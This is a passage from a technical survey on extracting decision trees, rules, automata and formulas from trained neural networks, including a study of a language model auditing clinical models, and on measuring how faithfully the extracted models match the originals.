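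Pruning does not avoid this choice. When a tree learns from noisy data, pruning can make it both smaller and more accurate. On the word-stress data, Craven's ID2-of-3+ learner produced trees with 137 nodes when it pruned and about 254 when it did not, and the pruned trees were more accurate (85.3% against 83.7%). A fixed network's answers contain no such noise, so unless a branch of the extracted tree reflects too small a sample, it corrects a real disagreement with the network, and removing it lowers fidelity.

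### Richer tests

Another remedy is to allow more complex tests at each node. Suppose a network approves applicants who meet at least five of nine conditions. A tree of single-feature tests must keep testing until five conditions have held or five have failed, and it needs 251 internal nodes to cover every order in which that can happen. A single m-of-n test replaces all 251 nodes.

Craven tested the benefit of m-of-n tests by running TREPAN with and without them. On most of the six tasks, m-of-n tests gave higher fidelity for the same number of nodes. The effect was strongest on the promoters task, where a tree with one m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

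Counting nodes flatters these trees, however, because the complexity has partly moved inside the nodes. Craven also trained ID2-of-3+ without the chi-squared check on longer tests that it shares with TREPAN. On four of the six tasks, the trees had fewer nodes but more conditions:

| Task | Nodes, with check | Nodes, without | Conditions, with check | Conditions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word stress | 137.0 | 66.0 | 258.0 | 630.1 |
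| Telephone faults | 215.0 | 143.2 | 475.5 | 737.0 |
| Heart disease | 13.0 | 9.0 | 37.2 | 56.3 |
| Promoters | 13.2 | 7.3 | 41.3 | 42.5 |

The word-stress tree ended up with half as many nodes but more than twice as many conditions, and it was less accurate.

Long tests are easy to apply but hard to reason about. The first test in the exchange-rate tree requires at least five of ten conditions to hold. A reader can apply it by counting, but 638 of the 1,024 possible combinations pass, and the reader can't easily see which of them the network treats as typical.

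The loan network's weighted sum is a slanted test, so a tree with that test as its only node would have perfect fidelity but would merely repeat the network's weights. That may be acceptable with five facts, but a weighted sum of a hundred features explains little.

A slanted test is most useful when the combination means something to the reader. Income minus spending, for example, is the money an applicant has left over. Designers can supply such combinations as features. Farooq and Iqbal did this for the drones and measured the effect with the depth limit fixed at 15:

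| Features | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 78.2% |
| With distances and other spatial features | 89.4% |
| With features of the messages as well | 94.7% |
| With features of the task as well | 97.9% |

The better features gained 19.7 percentage points, while raising the depth limit from 10 to 20 with all the features gained 7.1.

### Describing less of the network

A tree can also be smaller if it covers fewer cases. For the slanted boundary, a tree that describes only one fifth of the income range needs two leaves instead of ten for 95% fidelity. A bank that only wants to know how the network treats its poorest applicants can leave out the rest.

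Farooq and Iqbal use their full trees only for automatic checking. For human auditors, they propose tracing the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. An auditor can read these, but they may not have the full tree's fidelity. Drones were within two cells of each other in 7% of the disagreements between tree and network. The tree agrees with the network more often than average in such situations only if they make up more than 7% of all cases.

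### What readers can manage

Few studies have asked people to use extracted trees. Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed them two descriptions of a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. One was an extracted tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves), and the other was a much shorter rule list. The students answered five questions about each, such as which patients would benefit from a programme to stop smoking, and skipped any they could not work out in a minute or two.

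Students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The rule list was especially hard to use when a question depended on which rules applied. For one question, students had to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients who take arthritis medication, and 65% did, while 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. Readers of a rule list have to keep track of all the earlier rules, whereas a tree shows the relevant path.

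The students also compared a 15-node tree for the cart-pole controller with a decision set. Accuracy was at least as high with the tree, but the difference was not significant.

The study shows that the larger of two descriptions can be easier to use. It does not show how large a tree can become before people can no longer follow it, because it tested only one tree size for each problem. The participants were also more familiar with such models than most doctors or loan officers would be. Craven measured comprehensibility by counting nodes and conditions. He based this measure on the general finding that people prefer simple concepts, not on tests with readers of his trees.

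A tree can also be too small to show what matters. In the diabetes tree, Bastani and colleagues found a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol that predicted low risk if they had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A tree cut off after its first two tests would not have shown this pattern. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have helped them reduce their risk. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it could withdraw that care from the people who were benefiting from it. The pattern is very weak among patients as a whole. For example, the correlation between high risk and abdominal pain, another of these diagnoses, is 0.008 overall but −0.098 in this group.

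### Finding the smallest tree

Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and the proof by Koch and colleagues shows why queries do not help.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to install cameras at as few of a town's junctions as possible so that every street has a camera on at least one end. Define a function with one yes-or-no feature for each junction, so that each input marks a set of junctions. The function answers "yes" if the marked junctions are exactly the two ends of one street.

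A tree for this function can first test the junctions that have cameras and immediately output "no" if none of them is marked, because the marked junctions then cannot be the ends of a street. Fewer cameras therefore allow a smaller tree. Koch and colleagues enlarge the function so that this reduction in size determines which tree is smallest. A program that always found the smallest tree could then solve the camera problem. Querying the function reveals only the street map, which the town already has.

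The theorem assumes yes-or-no features and a function that can be computed exactly by a tree whose number of leaves is at most proportional to the number of features. The learner may make errors on a small constant share of inputs, but it must stay within that limit for any input distribution. The problem remains hard even if the learner is given the function written out as a tree. The result depends on the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, including randomised ones.

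*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* extends this hardness to finding trees within a constant factor of the smallest. It combines several copies of a hard function into one that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the copies do. If the smallest tree for one copy is 10% larger in one case than in another, the smallest tree for eight copies is 1.1⁸ times as large, or more than double. The error the theorem allows the learner depends on the chosen factor.

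A much faster algorithm has existed since 1989, but it can produce trees far larger than necessary. With n features, if the smallest possible tree has s leaves, both the running time and the size of the resulting tree can reach n^O(log s). For 100 features and a smallest tree of 16 leaves, the result could have 100⁴, or 100 million, leaves, ignoring constants.

The hard part is producing a small tree, not learning the function. Koch and colleagues point out that existing algorithms can use queries to efficiently learn any function that has a small tree, provided they may return another kind of formula. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that without queries, no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from random examples, whatever form its answer takes, if a cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe.

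*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for very small trees. If a tree with k leaves labels n known points in d dimensions, a learner can recover the labels with

2^O(k) × (d + log n)

queries. The number rises slowly with the number of points but exponentially with the number of leaves. The theorem also assumes as many labels as leaves, so that all the points with one label lie in a single box. A network with two classes rarely fits this description, because many separate leaves then share a class.

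These worst-case results do not rule out exact searches on small problems. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers for one family of NP-hard problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Where an exact search is feasible, comparing its result with a greedy tree shows how far the greedy tree is from optimal.

### Using the hidden units

Boix-Adserà's algorithm in *Towards a theory of model distillation* avoids the limits on queries by examining the network's hidden units. It assumes that the network computes exactly the same function as some small tree, and that the hidden units represent every step of that tree in a simple way.

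Suppose the tree first tests for a steady income and then for a home. The second assumption requires that some weighted sum of the hidden units' activity equals 1 when an applicant has both and 0 otherwise. The same must be true of every other path that starts at the top of the tree, whether or not it ends at a leaf, and the weights must not be too large. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take each single condition, such as "has a steady income", and try to fit a weighted sum of the hidden units to it. Keep the conditions for which this works.
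2. Extend each of these by one more condition and test the combinations in the same way. Repeat until the combinations are as long as the tree is deep.
3. Search for the tree that best matches the network among those whose paths all passed the test.

The search stays manageable because hidden units of limited activity can represent only a limited number of combinations with weights of limited size. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree if all inputs are equally likely. For other distributions it also grows with 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. This matters little for a balanced tree, whose number of leaves also grows with 2ʳ. But for a tree that is one long chain of 50 tests, 2ʳ is about a quadrillion even though the tree has only 51 leaves.

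Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. For trees of depth five, there are about 2.5 billion combinations of conditions. The program kept the 1,000 most promising combinations at each level and tested about 540,000 in all. Rounded to the nearest percent, four of the five recovered trees were right on 100% of inputs, and the fifth was right on 97%. When the program kept only ten combinations at each level, the recovered trees were right on 69% to 81% of inputs.

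These networks had learned small trees, so there was always a small tree to find. The experiments do not show how often networks trained on real data meet either assumption. The first assumption fails for a network with a slanted boundary, and no method of searching for a tree can fix that.

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, prove that some very simple functions have no small tree either. Their example is checking whether two points in a network are at most two steps apart, such as whether you can fly between two airports directly or with one stopover. A tree has to check the possible stopovers one at a time and repeat the remaining checks on different branches. With ten possible stopovers, such a tree has 2,048 leaves, and with 20 it has about two million.

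Le and Weber therefore extract a different kind of model instead of searching for a better tree. Their model applies one small tree at every airport, passes the results to connected airports, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. They find the small tree by extending Boix-Adserà's method, and they again assume that the original network's hidden units represent the necessary steps. The method is efficient only if the number of airports is fixed, the rounds are few and the tree is shallow.

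## Learning rules, automata and written descriptions instead of trees

Some functions that need an enormous decision tree have a short description in another form. One example is the function that accepts a string if it contains an even number of a's. A tree that tests one position at a time has to test every position, so for strings of 20 symbols, each a or b, it needs about a million leaves. An automaton needs two states and works for strings of any length. A network can label inputs for any symbolic learner, so the user can choose a learner that suits the function the network probably computes.

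### Rules and subset queries

The 1994 method that preceded TREPAN learned rules with either a plain list of conditions or an m-of-n condition. According to Craven, it relied on subset queries. Unlike a membership query, which concerns a single input, a subset query tests whether the network gives a certain class to every input in a region. A rule's conditions define such a region, so answering a subset query tests the rule.

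Subset queries allow a learner to turn one example into a general rule. Suppose an applicant has a steady income, a home and a phone contract, but no earlier loan and no debts. The loan network's total is 1, so it predicts repayment. The most specific rule for this applicant lists all five facts, and the learner tries to drop them one at a time:

| Condition to drop | Lowest total without it | Decision |
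|---|---|---|
| Phone contract | 1 | Drop |
| No earlier loan | 1 | Drop |
| No debts | −3 | Keep |
| Owns a home | −3 | Keep |
| Steady income | −5 | Keep |

The remaining rule (steady income, home, no debts) is one of the three that describe this network exactly. With 50 features, finding a rule would take 50 subset queries, far fewer than the millions of candidates in a search. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found learning more efficient than conventional search.

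Subset queries are easy to answer for the loan network because it is a single weighted sum, so a program only has to set every open fact to the value that lowers the total most. Hidden units make this harder. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, a second does the opposite, and the output unit adds the two and subtracts 0.5. The total is always 0.5, so everyone gets the same class. But Gallant's method works out each unit's range separately, which gives both hidden units a range of 0 to 1 and the total a range of −0.5 to 1.5. It can therefore confirm one rule for homeowners and another for everyone else, but not the single rule that covers both groups. A later method by Sebastian Thrun, validity interval analysis, works backwards from the output as well as forwards from the inputs and confirms more rules. But it also treats the hidden units in a layer as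 independent, so it can still miss general rules.

Craven gives three reasons for switching from subset queries to membership queries. Membership queries are simpler and take less computation, they work with almost any learned model, and they avoid the overly specific rules that the available methods for subset queries tend to produce. However, a tree's leaves, unlike confirmed rules, are not proven to agree with the network.

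### How L* learns an automaton

A finite automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns such automata from membership and equivalence queries. It relies on the idea that two strings can lead to the same state if adding the same ending to both always produces two accepted strings or two rejected ones. For the even-number function, "b" and "aa" meet this condition, so they can share a state.

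L* records the network's answers in an observation table. It begins with the empty string, which the network accepts because zero is even, and then queries every string that is one symbol longer. The network rejects "a" and accepts "b". Since "a" does not behave like the one known state, L* gives it a state of its own and queries "aa" and "ab":

| String | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | 1 |
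| a | no | 2 |
| b | yes | 1 |
| aa | yes | 1 |
| ab | no | 2 |

These five membership queries determine the whole automaton. Reading an "a" switches between the two states, and reading a "b" changes nothing. L* then makes an equivalence query, and the answer is yes.

The first proposal is often wrong. Suppose instead that the network accepts a string only if the number of a's and the number of b's are both even. It rejects both "a" and "b", so L* puts them in one state and proposes an automaton that accepts "ba", which the network rejects. This counterexample reveals that the ending "a" separates the two strings, because the network accepts "aa" but not "ba". L* adds the ending to the table as a new column, and "b" gets its own state. A second counterexample, "abb", adds the ending "b", and the table then distinguishes four states:

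| String | With nothing added | With "a" added | With "b" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| a | no | yes | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| ab | no | no | no |

Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so learning an automaton with 100 states takes at most 99 wrong proposals. Long counterexamples require few extra queries, because Rivest and Schapire found a way to locate the useful ending of a counterexample by repeated halving. For a string of 1,000 symbols, this takes about ten more membership queries.

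### Replacing the equivalence query

Because there are infinitely many strings, implementations usually replace the equivalence query with a test on random strings, and approve the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) used a programming language that also checks proofs to prove which guarantees still hold after this change. If every counterexample is genuine and some finite automaton matches the oracle exactly, L* always finishes, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. The automaton is guaranteed to be correct only if the oracle also never approves a wrong proposal.

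Random testing returns only real counterexamples, but it can miss some, so L* can accept a wrong automaton. A wrong automaton accepted this way always has too few states. If the network doesn't match any finite automaton, L* can keep adding states until someone stops it.

Random tests are weakest when the automaton and the network rarely disagree. For example, a network might read strings made of 26 letters and two parentheses, and accept those whose parentheses balance. An automaton that cannot handle nesting misclassifies one in 4,500 random ten-symbol strings, and one that handles pairs inside pairs, but nothing deeper, misclassifies one in three million.

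Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for counterexamples with the help of the network's hidden state. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. Their check works as follows:

1. Divide the possible hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. Treating each region as one state gives a second, rough automaton.
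2. Follow this automaton and the one from L* side by side, starting with the shortest strings.
3. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, return that string as a counterexample.
4. If one region corresponds to two different states of the L* automaton, find an ending that separates those states. Add it to the strings that led there and run the results through the network. If the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, return it as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
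5. If the two automata match everywhere, approve the proposal.

The method is not purely pedagogical, because its equivalence check uses the network's hidden state. Its membership queries use only the network's output. Every counterexample is genuine, because the program confirms it on the network, but an approval proves only that the two automata match. To avoid approving tiny automata too soon, the program starts with one accepted and one rejected string. Its first split can also create up to 1,024 regions, while each later split adds only one.

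Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on networks trained on seven simple languages, whose automata have at most five states. It recovered each language in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered exactly the right language from 36. In one other case, a two-state automaton passed the check even though it matched its network poorly. An older method, which divides the hidden states into a fixed grid beforehand, often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

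They also compared their check with random testing on two networks that had learned balanced parentheses, giving each extraction 400 seconds. The networks were a GRU and an LSTM, two common recurrent designs:

| Network | Fidelity, hidden-state check | Fidelity, random tests | Deepest nesting, hidden-state check | Deepest nesting, random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
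| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

The scores are for the networks' training strings. With the hidden-state check, most counterexamples let L* learn one more level of nesting. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted, even though the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The comparison puts random testing at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the tests used uniformly random strings. Tests drawn from the same source as the training data, which contained balanced strings and slightly altered copies of them, would probably have reached deeper nesting sooner.

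A network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The check found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But L* could not produce a usable automaton. Its last proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. L* treats every irregularity in the network as part of the function to be learned, so a network with many small errors leads to a very large automaton.

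### Automata from transformers

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can look back at the whole string at each symbol instead of passing a hidden state from one symbol to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the hidden-state check to transformers by using the activity just before the final output layer. It extracts Moore machines, which are automata whose states can carry any label, not only "accept" or "reject".

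They trained small transformers on strings of 32 zeros and ones to predict the state of a known automaton after each symbol. The table gives results for the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols, averaged over three transformers per language:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Fidelity of extracted machine | Exact target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
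| Starts with a one | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Moves on a two-square track | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Moves on a three-square track | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced pairs, no nesting | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced pairs, nested up to two deep | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of ones | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

In the last row, the transformers tracked the odd-or-even count correctly for only about 17 positions on average, and by the end of a long string they did no better than guessing. Yet in two of three runs the extractor returned the perfect two-state machine. The check works through short strings first, and a two-state machine leaves very few to explore. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds small, faithful machines when the transformer has learned the language. A reader can't tell from the two-state machine that these transformers hadn't learned it,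 so the machine still needs testing on long strings.

In a second experiment, they trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, as some earlier studies had done. For the "only ones" language, accuracy on the same kind of test fell to zero, but the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly. These machines had no state for strings that had already broken the rule, which revealed a cause of the failure that was not visible from the accuracy score alone. The transformers had never learned to recognise such strings because the training data contained none.

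Another research group instead trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton then reflects the recurrent network's states. The extra imitation step can also introduce more errors.

### Horn rules from language models

A relative of L* learns Horn rules when the inputs are made of yes-or-no facts. The conditions of a Horn rule are all facts that must be true, and its conclusion is either one further fact or a contradiction. Two examples are "if someone is a nurse, they are female" and "no one is both a nurse and male". Programs can reason efficiently with sets of these rules. Angluin, Frazier and Pitt showed in 1992 how to learn them from membership and equivalence queries.

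Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, identify three obstacles to using this algorithm on a network:

1. The network cannot answer equivalence queries. They test a batch of random examples instead.
2. A language model reads sentences, not lists of facts. They use a lookup table to turn each list into a sentence.
3. The network's function is unlikely to be a set of Horn rules, and then the original algorithm may never stop. They change the algorithm.

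A small example shows how the algorithm can get stuck. Suppose a network has two inputs, whether an applicant owns a home and whether they have repaid a loan, and accepts applicants for whom at least one is true. Only three Horn rules exclude an applicant with neither: "everyone owns a home", "everyone has repaid a loan" and "no applicant is possible". Each of them also excludes someone the network accepts. The original algorithm can therefore add one of these rules, remove it after a counterexample, be given the rejected applicant again and repeat this forever.

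The new version keeps the accepted examples. Once these refute every Horn rule that would exclude a particular rejected example, the algorithm stores that example as an exception. At the end, it returns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the network's function satisfies. In the example with two facts, the envelope contains no rules, so the description is true but gives no information about the network.

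The proof gives limits on the work involved. With v facts, m rules in the envelope and k possible exceptions, the algorithm makes at most

(2v + 1)(m + k) equivalence queries and (v + 1)(m + k)² membership queries.

For 26 facts, 20 rules and no exceptions, that is 1,060 equivalence queries and 10,800 membership queries. But the number of exceptions can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Blum and colleagues prove that finding the envelope efficiently in every case is as hard as efficiently learning arbitrary logical formulas in a standard form.

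They tested the approach on four language models, BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each. Every query used the same sentence pattern, which gave a period of birth, a continent and one of ten occupations but left the pronoun blank. The possible periods, continents and occupations, together with two genders, made 26 yes-or-no facts. A membership query checked whether the model's preferred pronoun matched the gender in the example. For instance, for a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, "She" had a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, so the answer for a male nurse was no.

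Blum and colleagues ran each extraction ten times with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries. With a limit of 200, five rules appeared in every run for all four models. According to these rules, priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are not female, and nurses are not male. Runs with the 200-query limit took 12 to 16 hours on average, compared with three to five hours for 100 queries.

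A simpler measurement of the models' average pronoun preference for each occupation had already shown the same stereotypes. Rule learning could have added combinations, such as an occupation that the models treat as male only in certain periods. The runs did produce such rules, but with 100 queries nearly all of them appeared in at most three of the ten runs. The exception, a rule from the larger RoBERTa model that male singers were born before 1875, appeared in seven. The rules also describe only one sentence pattern, and Blum and colleagues cite evidence that changing the tense of such a sentence changes the link between gender and occupation.

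### When the oracle does not know

A network gives an output for every input, but some outputs are not worth describing because the input is impossible or two classes are almost tied. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026), the oracle may answer "don't know", and the learner may return any automaton that fits the definite answers. The oracle can also give partial information, such as "if the automaton accepts this string, it must accept that one too".

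Stan and colleagues developed this to verify that systems are safe. In their example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track with an even number of squares and move at the same time in opposite directions. To prove that they never collide, it is enough to find a set of positions that includes every starting position, contains no collisions and has no move leading out of it. Many sets qualify, so there is no single right answer about whether some positions belong. The oracle can still state that if one position is in the set, the next must be too. A solver for logical formulas then fills the gaps in the observation table.

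In rule extraction, a designer could use "don't know" for impossible inputs, so that the learner would not add states just to reproduce the network's accidental answers to them. This might produce smaller automata, although the new algorithm does not always find the smallest one that fits. Stan and colleagues did not test the algorithm on neural networks.

### A language model as the learner

The learners described so far each return one fixed kind of model, but a large language model can choose its own queries, analyse the answers with code, and write a formula and an explanation in words. In the study of clinical models described earlier, Liu and Yang planted known flaws in the models to test how reliable such descriptions are.

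They used data on 19,435 stroke patients from an international trial, with 25 facts recorded when each patient joined. From the patients who joined earlier, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models:

- One copy predicts too low a risk for a particular group of patients. The error is 1 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%.
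- Another reverses the effect of an established risk factor.
- The third adds a sudden step of the same size, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before joining the trial.

GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models in three separate runs. Its only tool ran code that could query the model. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for but did not mention planted flaws. A typical run took 16 minutes and used the tool 12 times.

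| Planted flaw | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Risk too low for a group | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden step | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it is better to count the result as 23 of 24 flaws found than as 69 of 72. A script written for this task found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

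GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaw. When it found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But 21 of the 24 runs on unaltered models also reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those, Liu and Yang could not find the first problem listed in the model. The first problem listed is therefore a good guide only if the model has a serious flaw. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a predefined test. Most of these described something real but small, usually a step in the predictions of a model built from decision trees, which naturally produces such steps.

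The formulas were closer to the models than an "analyst's" in 28 of 32 cases by R², and in 29 by average difference. This analyst was not a person who queried the models and revised a formula in response. Instead, a program fitted one standard formula to each model's predictions. The average differences in log-odds were:

| Kind of model | GPT-6 Astra's formulas | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
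| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of readable curves) | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |

For a patient at 50% risk, a difference of 0.269 changes the prediction to about 57%. The standard formula allowed only two interactions between facts, while GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically contained about 25. The comparison therefore shows that the language model did better than a simple template, but not how it would compare with a skilled person.

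Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unaltered neural networks, both of which were small. This raised the mean R² only slightly, from 0.947 with queries alone to 0.951.

A faithful description of a model also includes whatever the model learned by chance. GPT-6 Astra reported 601 relationships from the unaltered models that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. An ordinary regression analysis of the training data found 101 relationships, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the language model's remaining relationships held, compared with 30% of the regression's. The language model reported 19 distinct relationships that passed both checks, and the regression also found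 16 of them.

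## Measuring how well the extracted model matches the network

Fidelity is how often the extracted model and the network give the same output on new inputs. It can be measured for trees, rules, automata and written formulas. A fidelity score means little without knowing which inputs were used and what score a trivial model would get.

### Testing on held-out inputs

The check takes five steps:

1. Before extraction begins, set aside a random sample of real inputs. Neither the generator nor the learner may use them, and nobody may use them to choose the tree's size or other settings.
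2. Run them through the network and record its answers. The true labels are needed only for measuring accuracy.
3. Run them through the extracted model and count the matches.
4. Report the share that match, with a confidence interval.
5. Break the result down by class and by leaf.

Craven argues for testing on held-out real data because the learner has not seen these examples, so the estimate of how well the extracted model matches the network is unbiased, and because each kind of case counts as often as it occurs in practice.

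The rule against reusing test inputs is easy to break by accident. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for the part of a language model that determines which closing bracket it writes. The first candidate was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. Somani then added the used test prompts to the selection data and tested the next candidate on new prompts, and it got 255 of 256 right. Only a version that kept all 144 of the model's attention heads got a perfect score on fresh prompts. If Somani had kept testing on the same 256 prompts, a candidate could have reached a perfect score by fitting them.

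The formula behind TREPAN's purity rule also gives a confidence interval for the agreement rate. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and the upper end adds the square root instead of subtracting it. If the models agree on 93 of 100 inputs, the interval runs from 86.3% to 96.6%, and if they agree on 930 of 1,000, it runs from 91.2% to 94.4%. Craven's exchange-rate tree agreed with its network on about 80% of 216 days, which gives a range of roughly 74% to 85%. That range may be too narrow, because the formula assumes the inputs are independent, but neighbouring trading days are often alike.

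The interval accounts only for the random choice of test inputs, not for the possibility that another run of the extractor would return a different tree.

### Comparing with a trivial model

Suppose a network answers "no" on 950 of 1,000 held-out inputs. A tree with a single leaf that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing. Here it is beside two larger trees:

| Tree | Network's "yes" answers matched | Network's "no" answers matched | Fidelity | Kappa |
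|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 0 |
| Tree A | 20 of 50 | 940 of 950 | 96% | 0.48 |
| Tree B | 45 of 50 | 895 of 950 | 94% | 0.57 |

Tree B has the lowest fidelity, but it is the only one that shows when the network answers "yes".

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses it to score formulas that classify objects in the sky, and defines it as

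κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two models gave their answers independently, each at its own usual rate. Tree A answers "yes" 30 times and the network 50 times, so pₑ is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.923)/0.077, or 0.48.

A fixed kappa threshold requires higher fidelity when one class dominates. If both models answer "yes" half the time, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a fidelity of 90%. If both answer "yes" 5% of the time, the same kappa corresponds to 98.1%. Craven's elevator tree, with a fidelity of 89.4%, would therefore describe a controller well if the controller stopped at half the floors, but poorly if it stopped at one in ten.

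For numerical outputs, Burger proposes a score that works the same way:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D is the average squared difference between two models' outputs, f is the original model, g is the extracted one and r is a simple reference model. A skill of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse. With the network's average probability as the reference, mean skill in the earlier experiment with local surrogates was 0.742 over all test inputs but only 0.258 close to the chosen points. R² is the same score with the average output on the test inputs as the reference, so it already includes a baseline.

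A more demanding baseline is a tree of the same size trained on the true labels. If that tree matches the network almost as often as the extracted tree does, querying the network has done little to make the extracted tree a better description of it.

### Fidelity by class and by leaf

An overall score can hide poor agreement on the cases that are hardest to tell apart. *AtomEx* (2026) extracts scorecards from image classifiers, each of which decides whether a picture belongs to one class. The scorecards agree with the classifiers 99% of the time, but most test pictures have nothing to do with the class. Among pictures that the classifier rejected by a narrower margin, agreement fell to between 51% and 80%, although this rests on two sets of only 13 and 5 pictures. When a scorecard accepts a picture that the classifier rejects, its explanation applies to the scorecard's own mistake, not to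 the classifier's decision.

Each leaf of a tree needs its own fidelity score because a person affected by a decision sees only one path. For example, the two-node loan tree has an overall fidelity of 87.5%, but its fidelity is 100% in the leaf for applicants without a steady income and 75% in each of the other two leaves.

Measuring fidelity at a single leaf takes many test inputs. If the two models agree on all 20 held-out inputs at a leaf, the true fidelity there could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. A tester can collect extra real inputs for a rare leaf, but should then weight each leaf by its usual share of cases when calculating the overall score.

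### Why fidelity and accuracy come apart

Suppose a network is right about 90% of borrowers, a simple tree trained on the same data is right about 88%, and an extracted tree matches the network 95% of the time. The extracted tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if the network was right in every case where they differ, to 95%, if it was wrong in every one. The network's advantage over the simple tree is only two borrowers in a hundred, so an extracted tree that disagrees with the network on five in a hundred can easily lose it. Only a fidelity above 98% would guarantee that the extracted tree is more accurate than the simple one.

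Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025) found such a loss in the insurance data described earlier, where the linear surrogate matched the network closely but predicted true costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them. The surrogate's error on each person is the network's own error plus the surrogate's departure from the network. If those two parts had been unrelated, the surrogate would have reached an R² of about 0.80. Its actual R² was 0.67, which means the two parts tended to have the same sign and add up.

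Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The tests covered new homes from that range and from both ends:

| Income range | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

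The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and at the top. But its price predictions were much less accurate than the network's in the middle and more accurate at the top, where both models had to extrapolate. Fidelity could not have shown this reversal because it is calculated without the true prices.

A third experiment had the opposite outcome. The data followed the curve y = x sin x, which no straight line can fit. The surrogate's fidelity and accuracy were both about zero, so its low fidelity correctly indicated low accuracy. All of Eshbaugh's surrogates were linear, so the study cannot show how often extracted trees do worse than trees trained on the data. On the tasks where Craven compared them, the extracted trees usually did better.

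### Are the network's errors part of the description?

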